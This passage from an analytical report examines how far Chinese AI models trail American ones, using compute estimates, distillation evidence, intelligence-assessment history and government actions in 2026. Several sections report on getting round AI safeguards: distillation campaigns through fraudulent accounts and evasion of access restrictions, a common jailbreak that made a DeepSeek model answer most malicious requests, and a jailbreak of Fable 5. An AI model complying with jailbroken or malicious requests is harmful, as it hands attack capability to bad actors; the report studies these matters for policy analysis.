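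CAISI and AISI also switched off the outer safeguards on American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get a more restricted version. An attacker limited to that version may therefore give up less by using an open Chinese model than the lag suggests.

### How a gap of 3% fits a lag of months

On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, reported that the best Chinese models were 3% behind their American rivals. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) attributes the figure to LiveBench, a public ranking. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and Exame's *Modelos chineses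 reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) gives 6% for June.

The 3% is a gap in score, and it can coexist with a lag of many months if both models are near the highest score achievable in practice. For example, CAISI placed GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 8 months apart, but on the three mathematics tests GPT-5.5 averaged about 98% and V4 Pro about 96%, a gap of 2%. On PortBench, V4 Pro was 44% behind.

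The effective ceiling can be well below 100%. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and both models always solve the same 80 and always fail the same 15, which are too hard or have faulty answer keys. On each of the remaining five, the leader has a 93% chance of success and the follower has a 50% chance. The leader scores about 84.7 and the follower 82.5. The gap is again about 3%, although the leader's odds are about 14 times as high on the five tasks that separate the models.

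Converting the LiveBench totals into odds does not remove the problem. Scores of 83.4 and 81.1 give an odds ratio of 1.17, which is 27 points on CAISI's scale, or about two weeks of American progress at 57.5 points a month. The calculation treats every task as equally difficult, so it hides any large differences on the few hardest tasks.

How far GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the task. Exame reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of working at a computer's command line, four points behind Opus 4.8, but only 13 on long programming tasks, where Opus 4.8 scored 26. It was about 5% behind on the first test and 50% behind on the second, harder one.

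Some of the narrowing on LiveBench may still be real, since a ceiling on scores does not raise the follower's score. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. To calculate a lag from LiveBench scores, an analyst would need to know when an American model first scored 81.1.

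## Whether a rival could be secretly ahead

Every lag in the previous section is between models that outsiders could test. A developer may have a better model that it has not released, so its released models set only a lower bound on the capability of its best model.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because, as the House Homeland Security Committee later put it, the model seemed too dangerous. A ranking of only the models on general sale would have left it out.

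Rankings can also change quickly once developers release the models they have been building. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

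Chinese assessors face the same problem when they assess American models. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China privately fears the model, which it cannot access. But they at least know that Mythos exists, whereas a government laboratory might not announce a similar model.

If both sides delay their releases, the true lag is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

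Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If American developers typically hold a finished model for two months before releasing it, a Chinese developer would have to hold its own for more than nine months to be secretly ahead. This is possible, since OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for nine months. But the leading Chinese companies compete for users by publishing their models, so a secret lead seems more likely in a separate government project, whose models would never appear in a ranking.

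### Computing power as a bound

Training a frontier model takes many chips, and chips are easier to count than secret models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where they go. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese article by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, cites Epoch's figures that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the chips by number. Many of China's chips are slow, so their number would overstate what China can train.

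The Chinese share also depends on which chips analysts count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. That figure excludes substantial numbers of smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total.

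The research organisation Institute for Progress has estimated how much these differences matter. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, which on its own would put China about 13 months behind. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, then

lag from computing = 13 × log(R) / log(16)

where R is American computing power divided by Chinese. Each doubling of China's total therefore removes 3.25 months. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch's range, China's total was nearly 50% larger than the median estimate implies, but the lag shrinks by less than two months. To draw level through chips alone, China would need 16 times what analysts think it has. A hidden domestic supply of that size is hard to imagine. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing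 power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire 2028 output of usable high-speed memory, Epoch AI estimates, its production that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Estimates of China's total AI computing power are rough. One writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from shipments, smuggling reports, production and rentals. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague instead estimated how much computing China's AI services need, and reached 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

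It is also hard to infer the size of a country's largest AI project from its total computing power. Most AI computing power is probably used outside frontier laboratories, as Epoch AI points out, so a government could redirect it to a single project. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad make up a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By these figures, which ChinaTalk calls illustrative, a Chinese state project that took over a third of the total would have roughly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The companies that lost those chips would probably release fewer or weaker models, which outsiders might notice.

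Better algorithms would weaken the bound further. A rival that could train the same model with a sixteenth of the computing power would cancel the whole American advantage, and counting its chips would not reveal this. Finding such algorithms usually takes many experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage makes a secret breakthrough less likely but does not rule it out.

### Other traces of hidden work

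Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales and compared this power estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Satellite images can help estimate a site's computing capacity, but they don't show what the computers are being used for.

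Power is also a poor measure of computing capacity when chips differ in efficiency. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would do about 40% of the computing of an American site using Nvidia chips with the same power. National electricity totals are even less informative. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China is short of advanced chips rather than power.

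A small project is much harder to see. Horinger uses about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a cluster of 5,000 would need about 10 megawatts and look like an ordinary data centre. The chips may also be in another country. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew in 2025 from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with the trained model.

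Discrepancies in trade records can point to hidden chip purchases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs offices may also classify or record goods differently. Epoch AI also uses indictments and press reports, but these mostly describe smugglers who were caught. Finished models can also show which chips were used to make them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them.

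Orders can also make a buyer look stronger than it is. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million advanced Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia, but the US government returned the applications without action, so neither company got the chips that way.

Staff movements could reveal a project if several well-known researchers left public laboratories at once or stopped attending conferences. Headcount is less useful because a capable laboratory can be small. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Stories about famous researchers returning to China can also mislead. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025.

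In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but AI companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to stop publishing. In 2023 OpenAI omitted GPT-4's size and the computing used to train it from its technical report, then put the model on sale. A sudden silence from every specialist in one narrow subject would be more suspicious than a general decline in openness.

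Human sources and intercepted messages can reveal things that evidence about chips and buildings cannot, such as how good a model is and who may use it. But an informant may exaggerate, and a rival can plant false information. One way to check such material is to compare its specific claims with technical papers and supply-chain data, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* does with a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder. Outside analysts rarely see what governments collect, so a lack of evidence in public sources does not mean that intelligence agencies have found none.

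### The argument from distillation

American developers have their own evidence about unreleased Chinese models, because some Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns by three companies that together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see that the campaign targeted coding and tool use.

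The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, 80,000 Hours reports. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

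These accounts support an argument that a secret Chinese lead is unlikely:

1. A model trained on another model's answers cannot become much better than that model.
2. A developer can collect the answers only once the other model is running and it has access.
3. Chinese developers depend on distillation for much of their progress.

If all three premises are true, Chinese developers cannot be far ahead of the American models they copy. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published with the Homeland Security Committee in November, endorses the third premise, finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, drew the conclusion in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), saying that China steals models "because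 it is behind us in the race for AI."

MiniMax's behaviour fits this conclusion. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company with a better model of its own would have had little reason to do so.

But the first premise is too strong. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also collect tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. A model trained this way can find solutions that Claude never gave it. So although Claude's ability limits how much it can help, the new model could still become more capable than Claude.

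The third premise is only partly right. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the 13-month lag that Chinese developers' shortage of computing power alone would produce, which is worth as much as having four times as many chips. Even without distillation, they would still have capable models. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the China committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that the laboratories' published papers contain genuine innovations. The numbers of exchanges don't measure how much each model improved, so they can't settle how much distillation helped.

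The House committees' report also contains evidence against heavy dependence on copying. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, as The Decoder notes. Zhipu therefore probably developed some of this ability itself, though general programming skill copied from Claude may have helped. The model arrived five months after Mythos Preview, so it doesn't suggest that Zhipu was secretly ahead.

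Both accusers have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and cites distillation as a reason for them, and the committees want tighter restrictions. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. DeepSeek's researchers answered an earlier accusation when they published their paper on R1 in *Nature* in 2025. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, a denial that does not cover Claude or the later campaigns. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

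Evidence that DeepSeek and MiniMax have distilled Claude should reduce suspicion of those companies more than suspicion of the Chinese state. A military laboratory could have a better model and refuse to share it, in which case the companies would go on copying Claude.

### Narrow models

The bounds from computing and distillation fail for some specialised military and biological models. Pilz and colleagues noted that training AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so AlphaFold took about 3 × 10²⁰. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip could train AlphaFold in about nine days.

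In November 2026, the US government began requiring licences for chips supplied to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. In three months, a cluster just below this limit could do nearly 8,000 times as much computing as AlphaFold took, but it would still be too small to change any estimate of China's total computing power.

Distillation has little bearing on such models either. A model that interprets sonar recordings or predicts the properties of proteins learns from measurements, and a chatbot's answers are a poor substitute for them. A rival with better measurements could be ahead in one specialty while its general models trail by months. To find such a lead, assessors would have to look for the specialists, the laboratories and the test data. A better design would not give the rival a working weapon, though. The rival would still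 have to produce and test it, which may be easier to detect.

### How much silence should count

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret lead, then searches for a year and finds nothing. How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely the search was to find a lead if there was one. Let *p* be the initial probability and *d* the chance of detection, and assume there are no false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a year of silence is

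p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the lead would require a vast data centre, *d* might be 90%, and the probability then falls from 10% to about 1%. For a narrow model trained on a few hundred chips, *d* might be 10%, and the probability falls only to about 9%.

Searching for more years helps if each year brings an independent chance of detection. If that chance is 10% a year, five years without a detection would reduce the probability that a rival is secretly ahead from about 10% to about 6%. If the same disguise works every year, the later years add almost no evidence. Several kinds of evidence can also miss the same clusters, since satellites, customs records and electricity data are all good at finding large clusters and bad at finding small ones.

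American intelligence both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union. After the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Analysts had relied heavily on what Soviet factories could build, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting about production. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so their failure to find launch sites was weak evidence that none existed.

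From August 1960, American satellites covered far more of the Soviet Union and still found few missile sites. Because the satellites were now more likely to detect any sites that existed, finding few was much stronger evidence that there were few. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, and the true number seems to have been about four. The Soviet Union could have built more of its first missile, but it had chosen to wait for a better one. Similarly, an estimate of how large a model China could train is an upper limit, and China may not have trained anything close to it.

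The Soviet biological programme led to the opposite error. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them. Biopreparat, which ran the factory at Stepnogorsk and officially developed civilian medicines, did much of this work. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the equipment inside, which looks much the same whether it is for weapons or medicines.

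An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the American government suspected a leak from a weapons plant. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. An assessor in 1985 might have put the chance that such a programme existed at 10%, and the chance that one so large would have been discovered by then at 90%. The lack of a discovery would then have cut the 10% to about 1%, while the programme was still growing.

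## How the estimates enter national threat assessments

American intelligence agencies have previously estimated how many actors could build a dangerous technology. From 1957, they regularly assessed which countries could make nuclear weapons. Many of those estimates are now public, so historians can compare them with what happened.

### Counting nuclear states

A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal judgement that American intelligence agencies draft and approve together. The first one on the spread of nuclear weapons appeared in June 1957, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them. Analysts concluded that up to ten more countries could, using their own resources, make at least a few weapons within a decade. They revisited the question several times by June 1963, looking at each country's reactors, uranium, scientists, money and motives.

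Politicians used such lists of capable countries to forecast how many would have the bomb. In a televised debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Early in 1963, a secret Defense Department study named eight countries that would probably be able to build nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. That March, Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

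| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, June 1957 | Up to 10 more countries able to build weapons by 1967 | 3 more had built them |
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 10 to 20 countries by the end of 1964 | 5 |
| Defense Department, early 1963 | 8 more countries able to build weapons by 1973 | 2 had built them, and a third tested one in 1974 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 countries by 1970 | 6 |
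| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 or 20 countries by 1975 | 7 |

The last column includes Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons but probably built its first by 1967. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today because South Africa dismantled its six.

Of the eight countries the Defense Department named, only China, Israel and India built a bomb. The other five had the industry and the scientists but chose not to. Four of them were American allies, and Sweden ended its weapons research in the late 1960s. The study may have been right about capability, but anyone who read it as a forecast would have expected eight new nuclear states instead of three. The study also left out Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, which all built weapons after the ten years it covered. Countries that lacked the means in 1963 acquired them later, much as falling costs let more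 actors rebuild an AI model.

Kennedy gave his warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said these numbers might follow unless the negotiations succeeded. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968. The low final count could mean that Kennedy was wrong about other countries' intentions, or that his policy changed them. A government that restricts AI models after a similar warning will find it just as hard to judge whether the warning was accurate.

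*Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, compared declassified American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with the programmes' real progress, and found that the agencies overestimated more often than they underestimated. It looked for the causes of these errors in politics, culture, and the agencies' structure and habits. Adding more analysts does not cancel out errors from these sources, since colleagues in the same agency tend to share them.

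The underestimates could be large too. On 20 September 1949 the CIA put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union had already tested one three weeks earlier. In August 1964 analysts had satellite photographs of a nearly ready Chinese test site, yet they judged that a test would come after the end of the year because they thought China could not have enough material for a bomb. China tested one in October, using uranium rather than the plutonium the analysts had expected. It is just as possible to misjudge how an actor will obtain an AI model, which it could copy, rebuild, distill or steal.

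The government also ran an experiment, later known as the Nth Country Experiment, on how much a small country would need to know to design a bomb. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to try it without access to secret information. A third physicist later replaced one of them. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

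When the physicists described an experiment they wanted to run, weapons scientists helped by calculating the result. The physicists also had to produce only a design. The material for a bomb is much harder to obtain than the knowledge, and the difficulty of making it has limited the number of nuclear states. No such obstacle keeps people from obtaining an AI model once its weights are public, although anyone who wants to use it for a chemical or biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill.

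### How agencies draft an assessment

An American estimate usually starts with a request from the White House, a department, a military commander or Congress. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who report to the Director of National Intelligence, can also propose one. A member of the council sets out the questions. Analysts then write a draft from intercepted messages, informants' reports, satellite images, information from allies and published material. Representatives of the intelligence agencies review the draft together, and an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text. The agency heads approve the final version.

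Review by many agencies catches mistakes, but it also encourages vague wording, because agencies can agree on a vague sentence more easily. It does little to correct errors that all the agencies share. If they all rely on the same satellite photographs, their agreement is no more reliable than those photographs.

Britain has a similar system. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of agency heads and senior officials, sets the priorities and approves national assessments that analysts in the Cabinet Office draft. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes its own assessments of cyber threats.

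This process suits nuclear programmes better than AI models. An agency can photograph a reactor without its owner's help, whereas the best evidence of who has a model is in company records, such as Hugging Face's download logs, Anthropic's account data and billing data from firms that host models. Agencies can ask for these records, but no company has a record of every copy, because people also pass copies to each other.

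### Probability words and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what this meant. Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and the official had assumed they were considerably lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the text with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

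Both governments now attach percentages to such words. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, and the British one is called the probability yardstick.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
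| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them so that analysts do not have to argue over a percentage point at the border. People who have not seen the table can still misread some terms. "Realistic possibility" means a chance only slightly below even, but it sounds like a warning about something remote. An American analyst who writes "probably" in 100 assessments should expect to be wrong in 20 to 45 of them.

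Analysts state their *confidence* separately from the probability of the event, as high, moderate or low. Confidence reflects how good the sources are, how well they agree and how well the analyst understands the subject. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

For example, the earlier estimate for a model with a million downloads gave a combined 90% range of about 11,000 to 540,000 holders. On the same assumptions, there is a 96% chance of more than 10,000 holders, a 64% chance of more than 50,000 and a 21% chance of more than 200,000. In the language of Directive 203, the model almost certainly has more than 10,000 holders, probably has more than 50,000 and is unlikely to have more than 200,000. The analyst would have to add in a separate sentence that confidence is low, because all three inputs were guesses.

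Probability words can be misleading when an assessment combines several judgements. Suppose it concludes that a group probably has a dangerous model, could probably use the model if it has one, and would probably try if it could. If each probability is between 55% and 80%, the chance of all three is between 17% and 51%. An attack could therefore be "very unlikely" on the American scale even though the assessment calls each step probable.

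CAISI's evaluations use similar language. Its July report on GLM-5.2 describes the Chinese model as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". If the American scale applies, that leaves a 20% to 45% chance that some other open-weight model was better. Applying the scale here is an assumption, because the directive covers intelligence agencies and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

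CAISI used "probably" when it compared GLM-5.2 with every other open model, some of which it presumably had not tested. It did not hedge its finding that GLM-5.2 has lower cyber capabilities than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it had tested on the same tasks. The "probably" therefore seems to reflect how many open models CAISI had tested more than doubt about its measurements.

### What the American and British assessments count

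Congress requires an annual unclassified assessment of worldwide threats. The National Intelligence Council drafted the latest one with all the intelligence agencies, and the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published it in March. It focuses on threats during the following year and uses information available up to 14 March.

The agencies give numbers for some threats. They judge that al-Qaeda probably has 15,000 to 28,000 members and ISIS 12,000 to 18,000. They project that the number of missiles threatening the United States will increase from more than 3,000 now to more than 16,000 by 2035. The top of the range for al-Qaeda is less than twice the bottom, whereas the top of the range for holders of a popular model was nearly 50 times the bottom. Agencies have watched al-Qaeda for decades and can follow its leaders, money and messages, but the holders of a model have only a file in common.

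The sections on AI and cyber threats do not give the number of actors who have, or could build, a dangerous model. The agencies write that AI could help design weapons and could influence cyber operations, but they do not estimate how many actors could use it in these ways. They call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, but they do not estimate how many months China is behind. The 2025 edition qualified a similar claim about China's strategy with "almost certainly", while the 2026 edition states the aim as a fact.

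In their terrorism section, the agencies judge that the most likely attack inside the United States is by a lone offender who lives there and was inspired by foreign propaganda. Lone offenders have the least help from others, so a model that replaced some of that help could matter more to them than to a large organisation. Membership figures for al-Qaeda and ISIS are of little use for estimating the number of lone offenders.

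The March assessment also predates Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April. An annual assessment can miss most of a year's progress in AI. For example, if other actors reproduce a model six months after it first appears, both events can fall between two editions.

Britain's NCSC covered a longer period in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give intrusion capability to a wider range of states and other groups. It also thought it highly likely that only the most capable states, which have the money, data and expertise, would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected almost all other attackers to use commercial or open models.

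These judgements give a direction and a probability and distinguish between classes of actor, but they do not give the number of actors in each class. An earlier assessment, from January 2024, went a little further by rating the uplift from AI separately for highly capable states, for organised criminals and less capable states, and for unskilled hackers. An analyst could combine such ratings with a count of each group, but the NCSC did not publish those counts.

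The NCSC also considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. That judgement now looks doubtful, because by July 2026 the best closed models were completing a simulated network attack without help in six or seven attempts out of ten. This does not show that the NCSC was wrong, since a simulation is an easier target than a company with staff watching for intruders, and "unlikely" on the British scale means a chance of 25% to 35%.

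Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, gives percentages for the likelihood of each risk, not for the number of actors. The 2025 edition places each risk in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. For a deliberate attack, the percentage is the chance that a reasonable worst-case version happens within two years. Officials judge it from the attackers' intent, their capability and the targets' vulnerability. The first two are close to the two terms in Singer's formula, which has no term for vulnerability.

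Readers cannot work back from such a percentage to a number of attackers. Suppose the chance of an attack in two years is 3%. Five willing actors with a 0.6% chance each would produce that figure, and so would 500 with a 0.006% chance each. Watching five actors closely might be justified. Watching 500 would be much harder, and the money might be better spent making the attack itself more difficult. The government treats AI in general as a *chronic risk*, a long-term pressure that makes other dangers worse. It covers chronic risks in a separate document and does not place them on the likelihood scale.

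On 22 June 2026, six officials from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement to business leaders (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. They expected frontier models to transform cyber operations within months. They did not name a rival country, estimate the number of attackers or give probabilities for their claims.

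The agencies probably needed to know only whether the number of capable actors would rise or fall. They wanted companies to install updates faster, replace old systems and limit access to important ones, and a company should do these things whether it has 100 potential attackers or 10,000. An estimate of the number would matter more to a government deciding whether to restrict a model. The agencies' sentence is correct whether falling barriers raise the number of capable actors from two to four or from 2,000 to 200,000.

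### Testing foreign models

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which created a faster way for measurements to inform policy. NIST reports that the plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and foreign systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security weaknesses and foreign influence that foreign systems may bring.

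These tasks cover capability, adoption and lag, while the intelligence agencies are responsible for finding out who intends to cause harm. The capability estimate in Singer's formula therefore comes from a technical centre that publishes much of its work, but most of the estimate of intent comes from agencies that publish little. Someone still has to combine the two, and a very detailed capability report can make the whole threat look better understood than it is.

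Some of CAISI's results bear on how many actors can misuse a model. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. A user therefore needed very little skill to get an answer from DeepSeek's model, though the answer might not have been useful. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a cyberattack. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse a model, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

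In a June 2026 report, CNAS, a Washington research organisation, argued that the government should assess what Chinese systems can do, as well as how far behind they are. An open model capable enough for an attack is dangerous however far it trails the leader.

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 after 22 days. With the British institute, it published preliminary findings on Kimi K3 after a week. Earlier results would help defenders, who could repair the weaknesses that the model is best at finding, although a government cannot recall an open model once it is released. Faster assessments also leave evaluators time for fewer tests.

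### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a judgement about an American model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates the order to 12 June, ten days after a related executive order. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

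The letter cited national security but did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, known software flaws. It objected that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Anthropic was arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero because everyone already had access to the capability. This is a good argument about the flaws in the demonstration, but a weaker one about the whole model. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although no tester had found one yet. The company said Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, so a public universal jailbreak could give a very large number of people the model's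 full cyber abilities until Anthropic blocked it. Anthropic was also defending its main product, and the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's account of the danger.

Nationality is a poor way to identify willing actors. The order would have left access open to any American criminal while removing it from foreign hospitals, banks and security researchers. The restriction makes more sense if the government was worried about foreign states, but a state can recruit an American or use a stolen account. The order probably uses nationality because export law relies on it. That law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

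The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as referring to an "evaluation of the diversion risks" that the two models now presented. In export control, *diversion* means that a product reaches someone the seller was not allowed to supply. To evaluate that risk, officials would have had to consider who might get access, how, and what they could do with it. Analysts of dangerous models want to make a similar estimate, but Lutnick's statement includes no number or probability.

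Anthropic restored Fable 5 with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, passed some ordinary programming work to an older model. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work with the company as ensuring "alignment" with American interests. According to Fox Business, it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Officials may have concluded that the filters reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, or that they had overestimated the danger, and knowing which would be useful for a later order.

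The government could reverse its decision because Anthropic still controlled both models. The company could cut off every user within hours and let them back in later. If it had published the weights, the same order would have stopped new downloads from Anthropic but left every existing copy in use.

### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. According to the Select Committee, they began in April by sending letters to companies that use such models. They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, and received classified briefings. The committees also used a September advisory on distillation from the NSA, FBI and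 CISA (NSA, 2026).

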